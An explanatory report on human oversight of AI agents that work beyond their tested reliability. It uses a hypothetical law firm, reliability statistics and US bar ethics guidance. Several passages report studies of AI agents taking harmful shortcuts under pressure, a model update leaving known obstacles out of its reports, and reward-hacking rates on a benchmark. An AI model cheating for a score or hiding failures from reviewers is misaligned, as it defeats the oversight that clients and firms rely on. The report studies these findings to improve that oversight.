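# Human Oversight of AI Agents Working Beyond Their Demonstrated Reliability

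## What is human oversight of an AI agent, and what counts as demonstrated reliability?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a search engine or an email account, without a human instruction for each step. Human oversight is what a person does to monitor, check, correct or stop such a system. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that policymakers and companies have converged on human oversight as a safeguard. In practice, it usually means that one person, the reviewer, checks the agent's outputs or approves its actions.

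People use the word "agent" loosely. The working definition in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), a study of software developers, is a system that plans and acts on its own towards a user's goal, using tools and interacting with its environment. This definition excludes software that only completes the line of code a developer is typing, as well as basic chatbots that return one answer to one question.

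A hypothetical law firm uses an agent to summarise contracts. Before relying on it, the firm's lawyers tested it on 400 old contracts they had already summarised themselves, and found serious mistakes in 8 of its summaries, or 2%. Six months later, a partner asks the same agent to draft discovery responses. In discovery, a pre-trial stage of an American lawsuit, each side must answer the other's written questions and hand over documents it requests. The agent has to read each request, search the client's files, set aside privileged documents (those confidential between client and lawyer), and write the answers and objections. An associate will check the draft before it goes out, but nobody has measured how often the agent makes mistakes at this kind of work.

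The firm is invented, but the setting is ordinary. IT Brew's *When AI is your law-clerk assistant* describes a Florida lawyer who gave an AI tool a demand letter and some invoices during a flight and got back a draft lawsuit that still needed formatting and fact checking. In the same article, the general counsel of Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, describes lawyers who already have agents working on several jobs at once and review the outputs as they arrive.

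### Where a person can step in

The associate could check at several points, and what she can see differs a good deal from one to the next.

She could approve single actions. The agent stops and issues an approval prompt, a request for permission to take one action, such as opening the client's email archive. She can judge whether opening the archive is safe, but the prompt gives her little basis for judging whether the finished draft will be good. Prompts also pile up, and Mitchell and colleagues describe users who stop paying close attention to what they approve.

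She could watch the run as it happens by reading the trace, the record of the agent's steps and stated reasons. If the agent searches only one manager's mailbox when the request covers three, she can stop it immediately. But she has to stay and read at the agent's speed.

Or she could wait and check the finished draft, which is how lawyers normally review a junior's work. But the draft wouldn't show her that two mailboxes were never searched. Partly for this reason, Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch an agent's errors.

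Finally, somebody could audit a set of old responses and their traces a few months later, looking for mistakes. An audit can reveal a pattern that no single draft would show. The firm can then send the other side a corrected answer, but the other side will still know what was in any privileged letter it has read.

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, all regular users of coding agents. The developers talked most about checking finished output. They rarely watched a run, and those who did mostly skimmed. Before a run, they also set limits on the agent, such as a list of things it must never delete, worked out a plan with it, and cut the job into small pieces. The researchers suspect that developers rarely watched because these short, simple runs gave them little to watch. If so, this explanation applies less to longer runs. The sample was also small and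 made up of power users, and 12 of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company.

### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, two things that the phrase "human oversight" tends to conflate. It defines control as operational, happening before or during the system's work. A firm that blocks its agent from sending email is exercising control, and so is an associate who refuses an approval prompt. Oversight happens either at the level of management and policy or after the fact. Examples include the quarterly audit and the partners' decision about which cases the agent may touch. Control is meant to prevent failures, while oversight mostly detects them, repairs the damage or gives people a reason to prevent the next one. When oversight does prevent a failure, it does so by triggering a control.

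Oversight and control can overlap. A lawyer who watches a run, ready to stop it, is doing both. Manheim and Homewood classify this as "active oversight", with the stopping as the control that her watching triggers. Checking a draft before it is sent out is harder to classify. They compare it to the work of a quality inspector at the end of an automated production line. One can treat the line as the system and the inspector as oversight of it, or treat both as a single system. They leave that choice to management but want it written down, because it changes what has to work. If the associate's review is part of how the firm produces discovery responses, the agent and the associate should be evaluated together, by how many bad responses get past both.

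"Human oversight" is ordinarily used more broadly than this. The EU's AI Act, as Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, uses the term for monitoring, intervening and overriding. The distinction is still useful because control and oversight have different requirements. Control needs either limits defined in advance or a human who can judge on the spot. Some limits are easy to define, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the firm. But no list of forbidden actions covers a wrong decision about whether a letter is privileged, so control in the discovery case depends heavily on the associate's judgement.

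And her judgement is only any use if she can tell that something has gone wrong. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the basic requirement of all oversight. For organisations with no better measure they suggest a crude one: multiply coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose the associate reads 90% of the agent's answers, notices 60% of the errors in what she reads (her catch rate), and properly fixes 95% of the errors she notices. Then

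0.90 × 0.60 × 0.95 ≈ 0.51,

and about half of the agent's errors still go out to the other side. The calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly over the answers, including the ones she skips. The firm can look up how much she read. It has probably never measured her catch rate, and the whole result hangs on it.

### What the agent has shown it can do

Demonstrated reliability is the error rate that an agent has shown on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. At the law firm, it is an estimated 2% rate of serious mistakes, with statistical bounds, when the tested version of the agent summarizes contracts like the 400 in the test. Poor scans or contracts in German would fall outside those conditions unless the test included them. The agent may also draft excellent discovery responses, but the firm has not tested it on that work and has no grounds yet for believing so.

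In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that reliability and capability are separate properties, so it is unsafe to infer that an agent can manage discovery because its underlying model scores well on general tests. A weaker system can be very reliable within the range of conditions it can handle, which engineers call its "envelope", while a stronger one can be erratic. Borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, they split reliability into consistency (repeated runs give the same result), robustness (small changes in conditions do little harm), predictability (the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (failures stay mild). Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

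One of their measures shows why an error rate alone is not enough for a reviewer. To score consistency of outcome, they run an agent several times on each task, take the share of successes *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. So a consistent agent need not be a good one. But if an agent gets every indemnity clause wrong and nothing else, the reviewer knows where to look, whereas the same number of errors scattered at random would force her to check everything equally closely.

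Real agents show a mix of the two patterns. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a page of measurements called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It includes results for an agent built on the older model GPT-5, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on the rest.

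Reliability can also fall sharply between tasks that seem similar. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for agents working alone inside the company. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model), 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. A manager who judged agents only by their monitoring record would have greatly overestimated their reliability at launching runs. Contract summaries and discovery responses are probably even less alike than these tasks.

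### Two separate limits

The agent may be working beyond its tested record, or the work may be beyond the competence of the person checking it. These two problems are easy to confuse because both end with an error that nobody catches, but either can occur without the other.

Suppose first that the associate is a litigator who has handled discovery for ten years. The work is untested for the agent but familiar to her, so she can recognize a defective objection. But she doesn't know where this agent tends to go wrong, and her skill won't catch every error. The answer "the client has no such documents" reads the same whether the agent searched three mailboxes or one. Missing a mailbox is a silent error, one that no failed test, warning or other visible sign reveals, and she will find it only by going through the search in the trace or repeating it.

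The agent is now back on contracts, and an employment lawyer is reviewing its summaries of reinsurance treaties. The 400 test contracts included plenty of these treaties, so the agent is well within its record. But if a summary misstates how a treaty adds up losses from a single storm, she has no way of knowing. The firm can still rely on its 2% figure. Her signature adds almost no assurance beyond that, though anyone who sees it will probably think it adds more.

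The two limits can also coincide, and ordinary staffing makes this rather likely. The lawyer who has checked the agent's contract summaries for six months is the one who "knows the agent", so the partner gives her the discovery drafts as well, though she has never served a discovery response. Mitchell and colleagues report that even experts over-rely on AI, especially slightly outside their own field, and cite experienced developers who use an agent to write in a programming language new to them. A contracts lawyer reading a litigation document is in much the same position, because the work is close enough to her own field for her to feel competent.

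The remedies differ too. The firm could run the agent on discovery requests from closed cases and compare the drafts with what its litigators actually sent. That would extend the agent's record but would not help the employment lawyer understand reinsurance. Bringing in a litigator would provide a qualified reviewer, but the agent would still have no record on discovery requests. Manheim and Homewood make the related point that further review helps when reviewers miss mistakes because they are simply fallible, but not when they lack the understanding needed to find that type of failure. A second employment lawyer, for example, would miss the same error in the treaty.

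AI safety researchers call an extreme version of the reviewer's problem *scalable oversight*. Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes that definition and adds that there is no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight methods in production.

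### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

People now hand AI agents much larger tasks. METR measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent has a given chance of success, usually 50%. *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (One Useful Thing, 2026) reports that the time horizon rose from four minutes in 2024 to 17 hours by April 2026, though METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with that set of tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the new figure at about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

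An agent with a week-long time horizon at 50% success still fails about half the time on tasks of that length. METR's original tasks are also cleaner than most jobs because they are self-contained, well specified and automatically checkable. OpenAI estimates that agents working alone completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in its own research work in October, up from 13% in March. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction.

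AI agents have improved more slowly on tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of them useful. Much of a discovery response is also hard to check. No program can settle whether an objection was reasonable, so the firm asks the associate to judge.

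Lawyers seem to agree that human oversight of AI is essential, according to TechTarget's *AI in law offices*. The article also counts more than 1,700 reported cases of lawyers filing briefs with AI-generated errors. We can't calculate a failure rate from that count without knowing how many briefs lawyers prepared with AI and filed without trouble. But in every one of those cases, a lawyer could have checked the brief, and the error still reached the court.

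Some of those lawyers presumably never reviewed the output. But people who do review it can still miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. An associate shows this bias when she approves an objection in the agent's draft that she would have questioned in a trainee's.

Rules that require human oversight generally assume that a person can provide it. Dhanorkar and colleagues criticize such frameworks for assuming this without examining what the work involves in practice. Where the assumption is false, the oversight is nominal, meaning that somebody signs off with no real chance of detecting or stopping an error.

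## How can anyone tell where an agent's demonstrated reliability ends?

Suppose the law firm runs its agent on 250 more contracts, and the lawyers who check the summaries find no serious mistakes. The agent's error rate may still be above zero. An agent that makes a serious mistake on one contract in 500 would get through 250 without one about 60% of the time.

Statisticians deal with this by asking how bad the agent could be before a clean run became a surprise. Call the true error rate *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention a surprise is anything with a chance below 5%, so the highest error rate still compatible with the clean run is the one that satisfies

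(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three: after *n* error-free trials, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. For the firm's 250 clean contracts the bound is 1.2%. To show an error rate below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 clean trials. At half an hour of checking per contract, that is 1,500 hours of a lawyer's time, and a single mistake along the way makes it worse. With one error the bound is about 4.7/*n*, so the firm would need some 4,700 trials to make the same claim. (The firm's original test, with 8 mistakes in 400 contracts, has an upper bound of about 3.6%.)

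These figures count only the mistakes that the checkers noticed. If the checkers catch 60% of errors, the 1.2% bound on errors they would catch becomes a 2% bound on all errors. Such figures matter to lawyers because ethics guidance lets prior testing justify lighter review.

### When the record stops applying

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that future work comes from the same pool as the trials. If the 250 contracts are all copies of one template with the names changed, they are closer to one trial than to 250. The pool changes whenever the firm gives the agent a new kind of task, uses it in a new setting or gets a new version of the model. Discovery responses are a new kind of task, so the contract record gives no bound on how often the agent might fail at them.

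A new setting is easier to overlook than a new task because the task looks the same. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes a benchmark in which an agent can use a safe method that keeps failing or a harmful shortcut that works. On average, the models took the shortcut 18.6% of the time without pressure and 46.9% under pressure. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest starting rate, at 2.2%. Its rate rose to 10.5% under maximum pressure, and to 40.3% when the researchers also gave the harmful tool an innocent-sounding name. These are 2025 models in a situation designed to tempt them, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often an agent would do this at a law firm. But renaming a tool changed o3's behavior, and few people would think to record a tool's name as a test condition.

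Model updates can change an agent's behaviour without affecting its main scores. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi quotes OpenAI's safety document for those two models, which OpenAI released in November 2026. The models performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Suppose the old version noted that it couldn't open a mailbox, and the new one hands over the draft without mentioning it. The agent fails as often as before, but it tells the reviewer about fewer of its errors.

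Switching to a different model is a bigger change. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, where a model gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A firm with a long clean record on one of these models would know very little about another. Knowing who made a model doesn't help much either. On a separate test of whether attackers can hijack a model by planting instructions in what it reads, two newer Google models were among the hardest to fool, with attacks succeeding about 2% of the time.

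The 0.8% figure is somewhat more precise than the evidence supports. Gray Swan ran each of its 25 scenarios many times, so we know a good deal about how models behave in those scenarios, but 25 is a small sample of all the situations in which an agent might cheat. By the rule of three, even a model that never cheated in any of them might do so in up to 12% of similar situations.

A record can also be wrong about the task it covers. NIST, the US standards agency, describes "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a test task using information it would not have in real use. The firm could cause this by accident if it tests the agent on a closed case and leaves the litigators' final responses in the client's files, where the agent may find and copy them.

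### Difficulty is a poor guide

Without a test record, a manager will probably judge what an agent can do by how hard the work looks, and assume that an agent that can handle reinsurance treaties can also fill in a form.

The best-known evidence against this is a 2023 experiment, since published in a journal as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group either no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with an overview of how to write prompts. Some consultants worked on developing and launching a product, which GPT-4 was good at. According to Business Data Solutions' summary of the paper (2026), those with AI completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality. Others worked on a business case that required combining a spreadsheet with interviews, which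 the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would fail. On that case, 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

These people could mostly do the work unaided, and the AI made them worse at it. The researchers called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged frontier" because tasks that seem about equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

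GPT-4's weak spots in 2023 are no guide to where a current model will fail, but current models' abilities are still uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question.

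The same five models could solve every group of related questions if they got several attempts, so they had the ability but used it unreliably. A test that asks each question once would mostly miss this. Kelly and colleagues at Google chose questions that at least one of five slightly older models had answered wrongly, so the failure rate on easy questions in general is presumably lower. They also tested single answers rather than agents doing long jobs. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which may matter to a firm whose case files contain many scans and photographs.

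Agents are also weak at work that takes judgement. METR's November tests put the 50% time horizon at about a working week, but Newsroom America reports that models in the same tests were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

One could also ask the model where it is weak. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tried this with models that read images. Each model saw examples of a kind of visual question and predicted what percentage of 100 new ones it would get right. When two kinds of question were compared, the predictions identified the one the model was worse at in only 52% of pairs, about the same as guessing. Choosing the examples differently raised this to between 58% and 68%, while using the other models' average score identified the weaker kind in 94% of pairs. The models also predicted about 84% whether they had answered their own examples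 correctly or got both wrong. An agent may know more about its legal drafting than these models did about their vision, but a firm shouldn't treat the agent's confidence as evidence until it has checked that confidence against results.

### Long tasks

Even when the error rate per step is small, the chance of at least one error grows quickly over many steps. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, points out that agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent that cheated at a rate of 0.8% per opportunity would more likely than not cheat at least once in 100 opportunities.

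The same arithmetic applies to ordinary mistakes. If each step succeeds with probability *r*, and the steps are independent, then *k* steps all succeed with probability *r*ᵏ. For an agent that is 99% reliable at each of 100 steps,

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

An agent could make only about one error in 950 steps if it were to complete 100 steps without an error nine times out of ten. By the rule of three, showing that it was this reliable would take nearly 3,000 steps without an error.

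The 37% is often too low, because not every error ruins the task. A coding agent that breaks something usually sees a test fail, reads the error message and tries again. If the agent repairs nine out of ten of its errors, the effective error rate drops to 0.1% per step, and the chance of a sound result over 100 steps rises to about 90%. Errors also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose the agent makes no errors in half of all tasks and errs in 2% of steps in the other half. It still gets 99% of steps right on average, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks without an error.

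An agent can recover from a mistake only if it notices the mistake while it can still undo it. In legal discovery, an agent won't go back to search a mailbox it doesn't know it missed, and it can't take back a privileged letter it has already sent to the other side. The pessimistic estimate may therefore be more accurate for discovery than for coding.

Time horizons avoid the problem of counting steps because METR scores whole tasks, including any recovery the agent makes along the way. Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph* that METR measures how often a model succeeds at each task, fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to success against the time people need, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also publishes the 80% horizon, which is much shorter. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, the 50% horizon was about 16 hours and the 80% horizon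 was about 4 hours.

Nobody would delegate discovery to an associate who got it right four times out of five. The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that there are no data at 95% or 99%, which are the levels that matter for relying on a system. One can at least extend the curve. With success plotted against the logarithm of task length, as METR does, a logistic curve through the two Mythos points is

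success = 1 / (1 + *t*/16),

where *t* is the task length in hours. It reaches 95% at about 50 minutes and 99% at about 10 minutes. So the same model has a horizon of two working days or of ten minutes, depending on how often one needs it to be right.

I wouldn't lean hard on the ten minutes.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. The simple curve is therefore least trustworthy for these short tasks.

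METR also has trouble measuring the limits of the newest models because it has few tasks that they fail, as it acknowledged in January (METR, 2026). For example, it estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026).

Besides being tidy and checkable, METR's tasks are easier than real ones in other ways. Witkin quotes a list in which METR notes that the tasks involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and rarely penalize mistakes.

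In real work, AI succeeds reliably only on much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He finds 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting in the AI's favour for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. That still leaves a factor of three or four, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work.

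An organisation can get a more direct answer by testing agents on its own work. The research group Epoch AI did this in November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two at the top of its own index of general capability. The law firm would test the agent on closed cases, then release it in stages on live ones. It would have to repeat at least part of the test whenever the vendor changed the model.

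## What must a lawyer do to supervise an AI agent?

American lawyers have long been responsible for work they delegate to other people, and bar associations have mostly extended the same duties to work delegated to AI agents. The American Bar Association (ABA) sets out these duties in its Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind lawyers only in the version their state adopts. A lawyer who breaks her state's rules can lose her licence, and a client can separately sue her for negligence.

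Three of the rules matter to the partner who gave the discovery responses to an agent. Rule 1.1 requires competence, meaning the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the client's matter reasonably needs. A comment to the rule adds that lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. The rule also covers the reviewer's knowledge of the law. A lawyer may work in a field that is new to her if she studies it or brings in someone who knows it, but the employment lawyer who signs off on summaries of reinsurance treaties has done neither.

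Rule 5.1 requires partners to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their firm has measures to keep its lawyers within the rules. It also requires anyone who directly supervises another lawyer to make reasonable efforts to ensure that this lawyer complies. Rule 5.3 imposes similar duties for supervising nonlawyers, such as paralegals and outside vendors. Together, the two rules create the duty to supervise, a lawyer's obligation to oversee work that others do under her responsibility.

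The Model Rules define reasonable conduct as that of a reasonably prudent and competent lawyer, but they don't specify how much of the work a partner must read. The comments offer a little more guidance. A small firm of experienced lawyers can usually supervise informally, while a large one may need more elaborate procedures. With outside help, the effort required depends partly on the helper's education, experience and reputation. Supervisors must also allow for the fact that nonlawyers have no legal training and aren't subject to professional discipline. The rules don't limit how much work one lawyer may supervise, though some other professions have such a limit.

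A supervisor who has made reasonable efforts does not break Rule 5.1 or 5.3 merely because her associate or paralegal makes a mistake. When the mistake itself breaches the rules, she is responsible for it if she ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. But she may never learn of a silent error. Whether she complied with the rules then depends on what she did before the error, including how she chose the task and who she asked to check it.

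### Lighter review after a test

In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The committee wrote that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool does and how it can fail, though they don't have to become engineers. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task.

The committee gave an example much like the contract work at the invented law firm. A lawyer who wants AI summaries of many long contracts first has the tool summarise a subset, reads those contracts herself, and finds the summaries accurate. She then doesn't necessarily have to read the rest. The committee also wrote that a tool designed for legal practice, or for a discrete task such as generating ideas, may need less independent checking, particularly if the lawyer's experience with it gives her a reasonable basis for relying on it.

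The National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) criticises both passages. Mississippi's bar had copied the passage about experience word for word. The article's case against relying on experience is strong. The ABA committee called AI "a rapidly moving target", so a lawyer's good experience may be with a version that no longer exists. The committee also cited a Stanford study in which specialised legal research tools "hallucinated", or made things up, 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools date from 2024, but a lawyer using them could easily have formed a good impression, because she would have counted any error she didn't notice as a success.

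The Washington State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice* (2025) describes a fictional lawyer, Lola, who has grown complacent about checking her firm's AI tool because her past cases went well. The firm has tested the tool, and it gives consistent results most of the time.

The contract example is better because it requires the lawyer to compare the summaries with the originals. According to the National Law Review, it still leaves out the stakes of the matter, whether the subset resembles the rest, and what happens if the tool changes between the test and the real work. It also gives no sample size. By the rule of three, a lawyer who checks 60 summaries and finds no mistakes can rule out an error rate above about 5%. If she has 940 contracts left, about 47 of their summaries could still be wrong. That may be fine for a first sort of old leases, but not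 for finding every clause that could stop a merger. It is also unclear what counts as "accurate", so a partner could argue either way about whether the tool, with 2% serious mistakes, passed the firm's own test.

The firm has no test for discovery, so it hasn't met the condition for lighter review, and the associate has to check everything.

Suppose the partner runs a subset test on the case itself, where the other side has sent 40 requests. A litigator answers ten of them by hand, including the searches, and finds nothing wrong with the agent's ten answers. That result is still compatible with an error rate of about 26%, or roughly eight wrong answers among the remaining 30, so it wouldn't justify leaving any of those unchecked. The ABA's example works because the lawyer has a large pile of similar documents, but a lot of legal work comes in batches too small for that.

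### Supervising the agent or its vendor

The drafters of Rule 5.3 had people and companies in mind, and state bars disagree about where an agent fits.

The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), Formal Opinion 2026-01, treats an AI agent much like a paralegal, describing AI as "best understood ethically as a non-lawyer assistant". In its example, an agent detects that someone has opened a new file, drafts a discovery response, emails it to the client and puts the filing deadline in the calendar, all without further input from a lawyer. The bar advises firms not to use agents on client matters without a documented human review before any action. It also tells them to define in writing what an agent may do autonomously, and to audit its logs regularly. The first two pieces of advice are hard to reconcile, since an agent that must wait for review before every action does nothing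 autonomously. Perhaps the bar means review only before actions with outside effects, such as sending the email.

The Oregon State Bar's Formal Opinion 2026-208, *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026), covers chatbots and agents that talk to prospective clients. One danger it describes is that an agent told to sign up a client might send an engagement letter on its own initiative, leading the recipient to reasonably believe she now has a lawyer. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) notes that Oregon applies Rule 5.3 to the company providing the service and doesn't treat the agent itself as an assistant.

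Supervising a vendor means checking its references, credentials, security policies and hiring practices. A firm could do all of this diligently and still not know whether the agent searches one mailbox or three. The Oregon bar also considers it prudent for a lawyer to approve an agent's autonomous actions, and it holds lawyers responsible for supervising the accuracy of all work product.

The Washington State Bar Association likewise says the duty to supervise means training the people who use AI and vetting the vendors who supply it. A footnote in the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead derives the duty to supervise "technological agents" from Rule 1.1, on competence. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, cover the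 supervision of nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems in one guideline and agents with authority to act in another.

All of these bars hold the lawyer responsible for the finished work, so the choice of rule makes little difference once the associate has the draft. It matters more when a partner delegates the work. If she thinks of the agent as an assistant, she will naturally ask whether it has done discovery before, but if she thinks of it as a vendor, she may be satisfied with a good contract.

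### Approving every output

California's guidance is the most detailed on agents. In August 2025 the state's Supreme Court directed the bar to consider moving its AI guidance into the enforceable rules and to look at agents in particular. The bar approved the revised guidance in May 2026. It lists preparing discovery responses among the tasks agents can do and makes lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice and filings. Lawyers must not let an agent file documents or communicate with a court on its own.

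Florida may restrict agents more broadly. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reports on a proposed opinion under which agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. A strict reading of that last restriction could stop an agent from deciding which letters are privileged. A Florida Bar committee will vote on the proposal in the second week of December, and a final vote would probably follow in the spring.

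The State Bar of California's guidance requires lawyers to arrange more oversight for systems with more autonomy. Autonomy is a fair guide to how much damage an agent could do before anyone notices, but a much weaker guide to how often it errs. An agent that has completed 3,000 trials without error may need less checking than a simple, untested chatbot.

The guidance comes closer to addressing untested work when it calls for periodic reassessment of a system's capabilities and risks, "including when deploying the system for new legal tasks". A partner who moves an agent from contracts to discovery without reassessing it goes against this advice. But the bar doesn't explain what a reassessment consists of, so one firm might run the agent on 50 closed cases while another might just discuss the agent in a meeting.

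The guidance isn't binding, and the rules that would bind lawyers are still in draft. The State Bar of California released the first version in March, in *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A new comment to Rule 1.1 would have required lawyers to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" of AI. LawNext (2026) noted that the comment made no exception for routine or low-stakes tasks.

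The bar's ethics committee changed the comment in June after receiving public feedback. The version that the State Bar of California then published requires a lawyer to exercise professional judgement about all aspects of her use of AI, including inputs and outputs. She must verify that the legal authorities she cites exist and are accurate, but she no longer has a general duty to verify every output. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists another comment period on the AI amendments, open until 12 January 2027, and the California Supreme Court will make the final decision.

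### The objection from efficiency

The March wording drew an objection that also applies to the guidance. In *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, Stephens (2026) argues that when an agent has made many decisions along the way, a duty to verify its output could mean either checking only the final document or retracing every step. The first may miss errors made in earlier steps, and the second requires the lawyer to redo the work by hand, which defeats the purpose of using an agent. Stephens works for a company that sells services to lawyers, and the committee had already replaced the wording the article quotes by the time it appeared in July, but the dilemma doesn't depend on that wording or on Stephens's employer.

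The usual reply is that reviewing work takes less time than doing it. The Alabama State Bar gives the example of a brief that would have taken a lawyer four hours to write but that AI drafts in ten minutes. The lawyer can't bill for four hours, but she can bill for the time she spends reviewing and correcting the draft. Even if the lawyer reviews the draft carefully, the client may well save money.

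How well this reply works depends on the task. Suppose a litigator needs ten hours to prepare a set of discovery responses, including six to search the client's files. If she can review the agent's draft in three hours, she saves seven. But if she has to repeat the search to be sure the agent missed no mailbox, the review takes nine hours and she saves one. Stephens is largely right about tasks like this, where checking the work means repeating much of it.

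One solution Stephens considers is an exception for agents that would require only thorough verification of the final output. That rule would be easy to follow, but it would leave the missing mailbox undiscovered. It would be better to treat agents the way lawyers treat trusted associates. Lawyers don't retrace every step of an associate's work once they have seen enough of it to know what they can leave unchecked. An agent can earn the same treatment on a particular task through testing, which is roughly what the ABA committee had in mind. Lawyers have to forgo the efficiency gain on untested work, but the litigator who spends nine hours on the first case at least finds out whether the agent searched properly.

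### Signing for someone else's citations

Courts have enforced the duty to check most visibly against lawyers who file briefs citing cases that don't exist. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York case in which a lawyer named Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research and it invented the precedents. Schwartz wasn't entitled to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the brief. LoDuca hadn't used ChatGPT and hadn't read the cases. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty jointly on both lawyers and their firm.

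In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers from the firm Butler Snow and removed them from the case. Only one of them had used ChatGPT, to add citations to motions that a colleague had drafted. The judge also sanctioned the colleague and the head of their practice group because they had put their names to the motions. The judge did not sanction the firm, finding that it had acted reasonably to prevent this kind of misconduct.

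The Washington State Bar Association gives a similar example. Anne, a senior partner, introduces an AI research tool with one short email of instructions. An associate uses it to write a motion that contains invented citations, and Anne, who is busy with a trial, only glances at the motion before filing it. The bar faults her for reviewing the motion so briefly, and also for training her staff poorly, having no clear policy and trusting the tool too much. Courts have dealt with similarly cursory review in debt-collection cases, where lawyers signed papers they had barely read.

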